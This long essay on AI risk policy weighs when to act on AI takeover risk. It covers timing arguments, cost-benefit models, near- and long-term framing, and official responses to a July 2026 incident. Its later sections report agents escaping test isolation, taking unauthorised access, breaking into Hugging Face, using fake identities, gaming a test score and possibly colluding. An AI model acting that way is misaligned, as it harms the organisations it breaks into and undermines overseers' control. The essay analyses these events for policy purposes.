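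Without an alarm, waiting until we're sure is a bad plan, though this doesn't prove that there is anything useful to do today. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses will be left. One way round this is to choose the alarm in advance. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them to. A government could likewise decide now which test result would make it halt a company's use of a model, and practise doing so. That would take little effort, and agreeing on the result would be much harder during a crisis.

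### No second attempt

People have made most technologies safer by learning from accidents. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and airlines repair the other planes. After an AI takeover, nobody would be able to correct the failure, and the damage would keep accumulating. Protections therefore have to be in place before the first failure.

This makes H very large, but it doesn't show that work has to start this year. If a permanent disaster were 50 years away and people could prevent it with a week's work, they could safely leave that work for decades. Irreversibility adds urgency only when preparation takes a long time or when nobody can tell how close the point of no return is. Both may be true of AI. On Cotra's route through an AI company, people could still undo the early steps by switching the agents off. As the company hands over more of its work, switching them off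 disrupts the company more, and there may be no particular day on which it becomes impossible.

Irreversibility is also a reason to hand power to AI more slowly, whether or not anyone spends more on safety research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. They showed that when a technology may do great good and great harm, it can be best to adopt it later if the harm is irreversible. Slower adoption also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a medicine that AI helped to discover.

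### Rules that agents will build on

The 1982 standard for sending email let senders put any return address they liked on a message. By the time fraud made this a serious problem, mail servers worldwide already relied on the standard. In the 2000s, engineers developed ways to check senders, but Google and Yahoo didn't require bulk senders to use them until 2024.

Companies now face similar choices about AI agents. They have to decide whether an agent must prove which model it runs on and who is responsible for it, whether people can read the messages agents send each other, and how to cut off one agent without shutting down a whole service. The agents in the July incident had to invent some of these features themselves, including signatures for their messages.

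Reliable labels on AI agents would show people whether a thousand reports that a system is safe come from many different models or from copies of one. But if agents can read the labels, copies might use them to find each other, which would make collusion easier. It would be safer if the people overseeing agents could read the labels but other agents couldn't. This restriction is simple to specify before companies build their products but expensive to add afterwards.

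An early standard could turn out to be the wrong one, and email shows that a late standard can still spread quickly. Once two dominant companies insisted on checks against forged sender addresses, bulk senders had to adopt them within months. A few companies also supply most of the leading AI models, so they could probably force a late change too. But fraudsters were able to forge email addresses for four decades before those companies required the checks.

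Hanson is sceptical of most early work, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) he doubted that people had to coordinate anything big far in advance. But he said that an especially early choice point could justify spending resources sooner. Of the four arguments, this one gives the most definite reason to act this year, because companies connect more agents every month, and identifying them would help the police trace fraud even if no AI system ever tried to take over.

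### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson's fullest argument against early work is *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expected AI to develop like energy or transport. Many suppliers would compete, abilities would improve gradually, and people would deal with most problems as they appeared. If an AI system that scheduled a company's taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the company would quickly notice and replace the system. Companies and armies already guard against coups by their own managers and officers, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders.

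If that is how AI develops, research on controlling it is premature until people have seen in detail how AI does the jobs where a loss of control would matter. Meanwhile, people could invest the money and pay for much more research later. Hanson thought early work made sense mainly for those who, like Yudkowsky, expected a few sudden breakthroughs to put one system far ahead of the others. He was puzzled that so many people who rejected that view still wanted to start immediately.

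His point about better-aimed work exposes a gap in the delay formula, which treats the work as equally likely to succeed whenever people start. Suppose the danger is certain to arrive eventually, and waiting changes the chance of success from q₁ to q₂. The two options are then worth:

start now: [1 − F(L)] × q₁ × r × H

start later: [1 − F(L + d)] × q₂ × r × H

With the earlier values, working now gives 0.85 × q₁ and waiting gives 0.70 × q₂, so waiting is better if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.21. A rise from 20% to 25% would be enough. Money invested at 4% a year after inflation grows by about 22% in five years. If the chance of success rose in proportion to spending, these returns alone would make waiting roughly as good as working now, even if no one learned anything in the meantime.

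Hanson's argument is therefore strong for a single project that people can do either now or later. It is weaker for a whole field of research, because much of what people will know in five years depends on somebody doing the work in the meantime. Unlike saving the money, funding research now lets researchers test groups of agents and find out which problems deserve more money, and it lets students who start now become experienced by then.

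Hanson's reassurance about coups and insurance also fits some dangers better than others. Insurance can cover a car crash but could not compensate anyone for a takeover. Hanson wasn't much worried about someone else losing control of their company, because his own would be unaffected. That reasoning is weaker if both companies use copies of the same model, because the copies could fail or turn against their owners together.

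Hanson wanted to see details of how AI behaves in situations where losing control matters. Since 2022, OpenAI has obtained records of 1,200 agents in such a situation. By Hanson's own test, it is now time for research on groups of agents, but still too early for detailed plans to control a superintelligence that nobody knows how to build.

### Which work to do first

Ord had made a similar point in 2014 about the difficulty of aiming early work well, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another danger was greater, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

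He didn't conclude that everyone should wait, because some kinds of work are worth more the earlier people do them:

- **Course setting:** working out which problems matter. If people are heading the wrong way, they gain more by turning round sooner.
- **Self-improvement:** gaining skills, influence or a better-run organisation, which people can then use for longer.
- **Growth:** recruiting people and raising money. Ord thought that an hour spent on this early could produce a hundred hours of work later.

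Early efforts to build up money, skills and allies depend less on predicting the risk correctly, because people can redirect these resources when they learn more. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. He thought technical research was also worth doing early if it helped with one of these aims, for example by showing whether a danger is credible.

But he was writing when experts in a survey put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%, and he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His median date for AI that could take over the world is now 2038, and he puts the chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now at 80%. If it arrives in 2038, only 12 years are left. The reasoning that supported recruitment over technical research in 2014 now supports doing much more technical research.

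Ord doesn't think the chance that AI will soon transform the world rules out slow projects. He gives AI that powerful about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He adds that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so each extra person achieves more now. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI.

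### Small chances of enormous losses

Almost any project can look worthwhile if we assume it could prevent a large enough harm. Suppose 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, and a project has one chance in a trillion of saving them all. It would save 10,000 lives on average, so a government following this reasoning might close a hospital to pay for it. Etzioni made this objection by comparing worries about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any cost.

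Enormous values of H are doubtful for another reason. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for spending overwhelming sums on reducing it. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out each century, surviving this one gains only about four more centuries on average, because a later disaster will probably wipe it out. At 1% a century, it gains 99. Anyone who claims both a very high risk and a vast future has to assume that the risk will soon fall and stay low.

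The objection is a good reply to any argument that relies on trillions of future people. But the case for working to prevent AI takeover can be made by counting only people alive today or in the next few decades, and valuing their lives as governments already do when they decide whether to make a road safer.

### Two ordinary cost-benefit calculations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, did this for a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They reject astronomical values as a basis for policy, because voters would never accept the sacrifices that would follow. They estimated that their programme would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their most cautious calculation runs as follows:

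1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
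5. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive now. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is the weak part of the argument because it is their judgement, not a measurement. If the true figure is below about 0.06 points, the cautious version no longer covers its cost. But most of the money would go to pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. At the same cautious prices, that $10 billion is worth spending if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

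Even a sceptic might accept spending the $10 billion. The sceptics of 2023 gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.016% a decade, and the $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed a tenth of one decade's risk. Most sceptics would put less of the risk in this decade, so they would want the money to remove a larger share of it.

Jones asked how much the United States should spend on AI risk alone. He compared the risk with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. The table shows his model's assumptions.

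| Assumption | Main case | Range in simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI kills everyone if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 to 20 |
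| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

In the main case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives. If the danger is 20 years away, the best level is still 10.2%, so in this model a more distant danger is a reason to spend somewhat less each year, but not to wait. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, the best level averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of them.

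In 33% of the simulations, however, the best level was zero. Jones gives an approximate rule for when that happens:

share removed by a year's GDP × years until the danger × value of the removable risk < 1

The last term is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. It is 0.6 in the main case, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The sceptics' estimate is about that low, so under Jones's other assumptions it also implies spending nothing.

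The two calculations have different implications for sceptics because they assume very different returns on the first few billion dollars. In Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum, spread over three dangers, to lower risk by about 20 times as much. Jones's model undervalues the first spending if a few cheap precautions would prevent much of the harm, as they might have in July, but Shulman and Thornley overvalue it if nobody knows what to spend the money on.

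Both calculations are about how much to spend, but neither compares spending this year with spending in five years. Both also count only deaths, so a takeover that left everyone alive would count as no loss. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

### How much effort the arguments support

The arguments support spending more on the risk than people do now, but a range from nothing to 15.8% of GDP is too wide to set a budget. The arguments also don't establish what share of AI funding should go to takeover instead of present harms. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, and their programme would raise it to as much as $1 billion, or about 0.003% of US GDP. Jones suggests considering a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

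How that money is divided matters at least as much as the total. For the risk that AI systems act together, the four arguments and the objections to them support roughly this order of priority.

| Work | When | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide how agents identify themselves and who can read their messages | Now | Changing this gets harder as more companies connect their agents |
| Agree which test results will trigger which response | Now | People probably won't agree on what a sign means after it appears |
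| Train independent investigators | Now | Training takes years, and the skills are useful for many problems |
| Test whether models report each other | Now, and again for each new model | The results show where later money should go |
| Design detailed defences against superintelligence | Mostly later | Nobody knows what such systems will look like |

The work in the first four rows would be worth a small budget even to someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, because it also helps against fraud, price collusion and agents that break into other companies. Justifying a much larger budget would take better evidence about q and r than anyone has now, and the tests in the fourth row are a cheap way to get some. If differently trained models reliably report each other, even when they don't know they are being tested, governments could reasonably spend less.

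## Whether near-term and long-term risks can be separated

Some researchers think it is a mistake to contrast near-term and long-term risks. They argue that the labels mix up several questions, that the same measures often reduce both kinds of risk, or that today's small harms could build up into a catastrophe. The difficulty for all these arguments is that some measures help with only one kind of risk, so anyone with a fixed budget still has to choose.

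### Four questions under one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers had defined the two labels and found that people used them to answer four different questions at once:

- Does the problem come from today's AI or from much more capable AI?
- Will people feel the effects soon or far in the future?
- Do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
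- How many people would it affect, and how badly?

Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already grappling with, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. Hacking by AI agents fits both definitions, because companies are dealing with it now and it will probably get much worse as agents improve.

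The four questions also have different answers for the cases that matter here.

| Case | AI it requires | When people feel the effects | State of the evidence | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased loan decisions | Today's | Now, and possibly for generations | Well documented | Many people, some of them badly |
| Price collusion between programs | Today's or simpler | Now | Well documented | Many people, slightly |
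| The July 2026 attack | Today's | Now | Well documented | A few companies |
| AI takeover | Much more capable | Unknown date, then permanently | Disputed | Everyone |

An AI system that exists today can do long-term harm. If it denies a family a mortgage in 2026, the family may have less to leave its children in 2060. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases because they fit neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label. Groups of ordinary agents were overlooked in a similar way. People tended to discuss AI systems acting together as part of superintelligence, although the systems that did so in July were only somewhat better than the ones companies were already selling.

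The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have led people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 Oren Etzioni responded to Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

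Clearer terms would have prevented some of that argument, but a funder who knows that a risk is extreme, disputed and dependent on better AI still has to decide whether to fund work on it. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that people would have different priorities even if they agreed on definitions. Some think we owe more to people alive today, or to the worst off. People also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Problems that could be extreme also tend to be uncertain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is the main source of division in the field.

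### Measures that help with both

Baum (2016) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people do not have to choose between near-term and long-term risks, because three measures could address both. AI researchers could aim to benefit society instead of treating better technology as an end in itself. They could also do more technical research on safety, and governments could write AI policy and hire people who understand AI. To illustrate the technical research, Baum compared a drone that is supposed to kill terrorists but also kills civilians with a future superintelligence that is supposed to trade shares but ends up attacking people. In both cases a machine does harm while pursuing another goal, so research on preventing such side effects could help with both.

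*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) recommends starting with near-term problems, because officials and most AI researchers care more about them. The habits and skills developed in that work would still exist when the harder problems arrived. For example, a government that hires engineers to write rules for self-driving cars can consult them when AI agents start breaking into companies' computer systems.

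Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, similarly argued that each group of researchers has reason to care about the other's work. The policies and research directions that people choose today may shape what happens much later, which matters to those who worry about the distant future. Those who work on present problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

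People can also support the same measure for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the near-term and long-term groups look for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal theory for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, a civil-rights lawyer might support a law requiring companies to report AI failures because some of those failures hurt her clients, while someone who fears an AI takeover might support it because an early failure could be a warning.

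Some ethicists have suggested handling the dispute the way companies handle risk. A company lists its risks, estimates the likelihood and damage of each, and decides which to accept, reduce or insure against, and which activities to stop. A shipping firm can repair a leaking valve this week while planning a fleet that will run on a different fuel in 20 years, and its directors don't have to agree on which is the "real" problem. This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks taking one risk seriously means dismissing the other. But it works less well when the estimates are as far apart as the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, because people who disagree that much will put the same risk at opposite ends of the list. The list also leaves out the harm that delay can cause.

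Baum conceded that some technical research applies only to particular kinds of AI, and so interests only people who focus on near-term risks or only those who focus on long-term risks. The Future of Life Institute (2018) compared the funding for the two fields to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", but a regulator with a fixed staff still has to divide its time between them.

### Whether small harms build up into a catastrophe

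Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the separation between near-term and long-term risks. On what she calls the decisive view, an existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. If the accumulative view is right, efforts to reduce fake news or make software more secure may also reduce existential risk.

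Her hypothetical scenario is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot. Governments are too busy with domestic problems to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

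In Kasirzadeh's story, the economy breaks down without any AI system taking over. This differs even from Critch's account of an automated economy, in which production continues after people have lost control of it. Groups of agents could still contribute to the breakdown, since an attack like the one in July could hit a power company instead of Hugging Face, as one of the disruptions or as the final shock.

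Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but because most of those economies and supply chains recovered, it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

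Her argument also depends on how the harms combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe shock has a 1% chance of permanently destroying a healthy society, and that five AI harms each make society more fragile.

| How the harms combine | Chance with all five | Chance after fixing one | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each adds 0.5 percentage points | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points |
| Each multiplies the chance by 1.5 | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5 points |

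If the harms multiply, fixing any one of them is worth five times as much as if they add up. Kasirzadeh expects harms to amplify each other, but she describes the mechanism without measuring it and suggests computer simulations as the next step. She also restricts the claim to harms serious enough to weaken whole systems, so a biased hiring program doesn't count as an existential risk merely because it is harmful.

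Even if she is right, the two dangers call for different measures. She recommends central control over advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, with international monitoring like that used for nuclear weapons. For an accumulating catastrophe, she recommends many separate bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches, with central oversight for the most advanced AI and separate monitoring for everything else. This design is reasonable, but a government would have to fund both parts.

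### Sorting five measures

How much the choice matters depends on the measures. The table takes five common proposals and asks which risk each one would reduce.

| Measure | Present harms | AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing agents in groups | Helps with price collusion and attacks on other companies | Helps, if the tests include plots against people |
| Reporting incidents | Helps | Helps, if companies also have to report near misses |
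| Rules against biased decisions | Help a lot | Help very little |
| Limits on training | Help little | Help, mainly by gaining time |
| Research on AI aims | Helps with cheating and misleading answers | Helps, if the results hold for more capable AI |

The same laboratory can test groups of AI agents for near-term risks, such as sellers fixing prices, and long-term risks, such as copies of a system covering for each other, but each risk needs its own experiment. A simulated market with two sellers provides almost no evidence about whether a thousand copies would keep quiet about a plot. A laboratory with time for only one of these experiments has to choose which risk to study.

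Whether incident reporting helps with both near-term and long-term risks depends largely on how legislators define an incident. If companies have to report only events that cause injury or financial loss, officials will hear about frauds and crashes. Under that rule, they wouldn't have heard about the alarm at OpenAI two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Requiring companies to report near misses as well would add some paperwork but make the same system useful for both kinds of risk.

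A rule that banks must check their lending software for discrimination protects borrowers now, but it would do almost nothing to stop a group of agents from taking over an AI company. It might help slightly by giving regulators practice, as Baum expects, or by preserving public trust, as Kasirzadeh's argument implies. But the rule should be defended on the much stronger ground that discrimination hurts people.

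By contrast, limits on training would mainly address long-term risks. A cap on the computing power that companies may use to train one model could delay the systems that a takeover would require, and it might also delay some new forms of misuse. It would not affect the bank's software, because a program that scores loan applications needs very little computing power. The cap would also have real drawbacks, and most of its benefit would depend on how people use the extra time.

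Research on AI aims is harder to classify as near-term or long-term. The July agents pursued a high test score in ways their developers didn't want, so a method that made agents pursue what people meant would already have been useful. But such a method can't help when the person giving the instructions intends harm, because an agent perfectly aligned with a fraudster would be very good at helping with the fraud.

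Measures against near-term and long-term risks overlap only partly. The overlap is largest for testing and reporting, and even there it depends on details that somebody has to ask for. People who worry about a takeover could probably achieve a good deal by improving measures that others already want, for instance by having a reporting law cover near misses. They would still have to make a separate case for limits on training, against people who would rather spend the same effort on preventing discrimination.

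### Before and after July 2026

Before the incident, most institutions treated AI systems acting together as a problem for later, if they discussed it at all. Governments shifted their attention away from existential risk at their Paris summit in February 2025. That September, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch published a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), whose subtitle rejected a focus on "AGI and Longtermist Abstractions". Its staff wrote that they took long-term risks seriously too, but thought extreme positions, such as those about superintelligence, got in the way of governing AI well. The International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, discussed loss of control at length and recorded wide disagreement about how likely it was.

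In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the summer's incidents at Level 2 on the institute's loss-of-control scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The paper covers the attack on Hugging Face, three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and a British government test in which an agent used fake identities to push malicious code. The institute chose Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and had repeatedly taken access that nobody had given them. It also concluded that the agents were trying to finish their tasks and had no broader goal. It listed how the agents worked together as an open question.

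The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, went further in September. Its memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) recommends testing agents together for conflict and collusion, giving them standard identities, and reporting incidents before they spread. It also recommends constant monitoring with automatic containment, and using liability and insurance to reward companies for good behaviour. The memo grew out of a workshop at a Paris conference earlier in the year, with the Brookings Institution as a partner. Brookings had also published the 2025 commentary that put other AI risks first, so the two sides already cooperate to some extent.

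AI companies and their staff mostly talked about the speed of AI development. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned that AI research done by AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the ability to slow down but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

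OpenAI's endorsement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for slowing down "at some point in the future". The company was therefore describing a future danger that requires preparation now, which is consistent if the tools take a long time to build. But the statement is about how fast AI improves and contains no request about how agents behave in groups, although slower progress would leave more time to study that.

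### Old laws and new cases

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, but it might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Either way, the orders could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

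California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented the state's lawsuit against OpenAI as a case about a badly run company. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had found. Both could be right, since a problem shared by every major lab can still be worse at a careless one.

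A US House subcommittee had already requested a briefing, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that had demanded answers about the breach.

The European Commission has moved more slowly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. Officially, it had only requested information, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported the same position two days later. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European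 companies, and how the two firms have since changed their risk assessments.

The EU's AI Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. For anyone worried about a takeover, whether it does matters more than the size of a fine. In the route to takeover that Cotra describes, the dangerous steps happen inside an AI company, among models it may never sell. A law that applied only to products would protect customers from present harms but would not cover those steps.

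The table separates what people have said from what they have done, as of early December 2026.

| Response | What it amounts to so far | Does it address agents acting together? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | A request to the US government | Not directly |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's memo | Recommendations | Yes, including collusion |
| OpenAI's promise of better isolation and monitoring | A company's commitment | Partly, by making contact harder |
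| California's suit | A case before a court | As part of the facts, not as a separate wrong |
| EU investigations | Requests for information, with formal steps planned | Only if the Commission chooses to ask |

None of these is a new law or a public budget. When EU legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, they had never seen a thousand agents organise themselves, and California is relying on unfair-business and public-nuisance laws that are far older than AI agents. This supports Baum's view that rules written for today's problems can still help with new ones. It also means officials have so far responded much more to the break-in than to the agents' cooperation in carrying it out.

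Some people think that emphasis is right. Bonta treats the July attack as negligence, much as Heidy Khlaaf does, and Narayanan and Kapoor still think the extinction warnings are mistaken. A court that agreed with Bonta could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly and monitor them more closely, measures that would probably have prevented the attack. A separate order would be needed to test whether agents would report each other if the isolation failed again, unless a company chose to test this itself.
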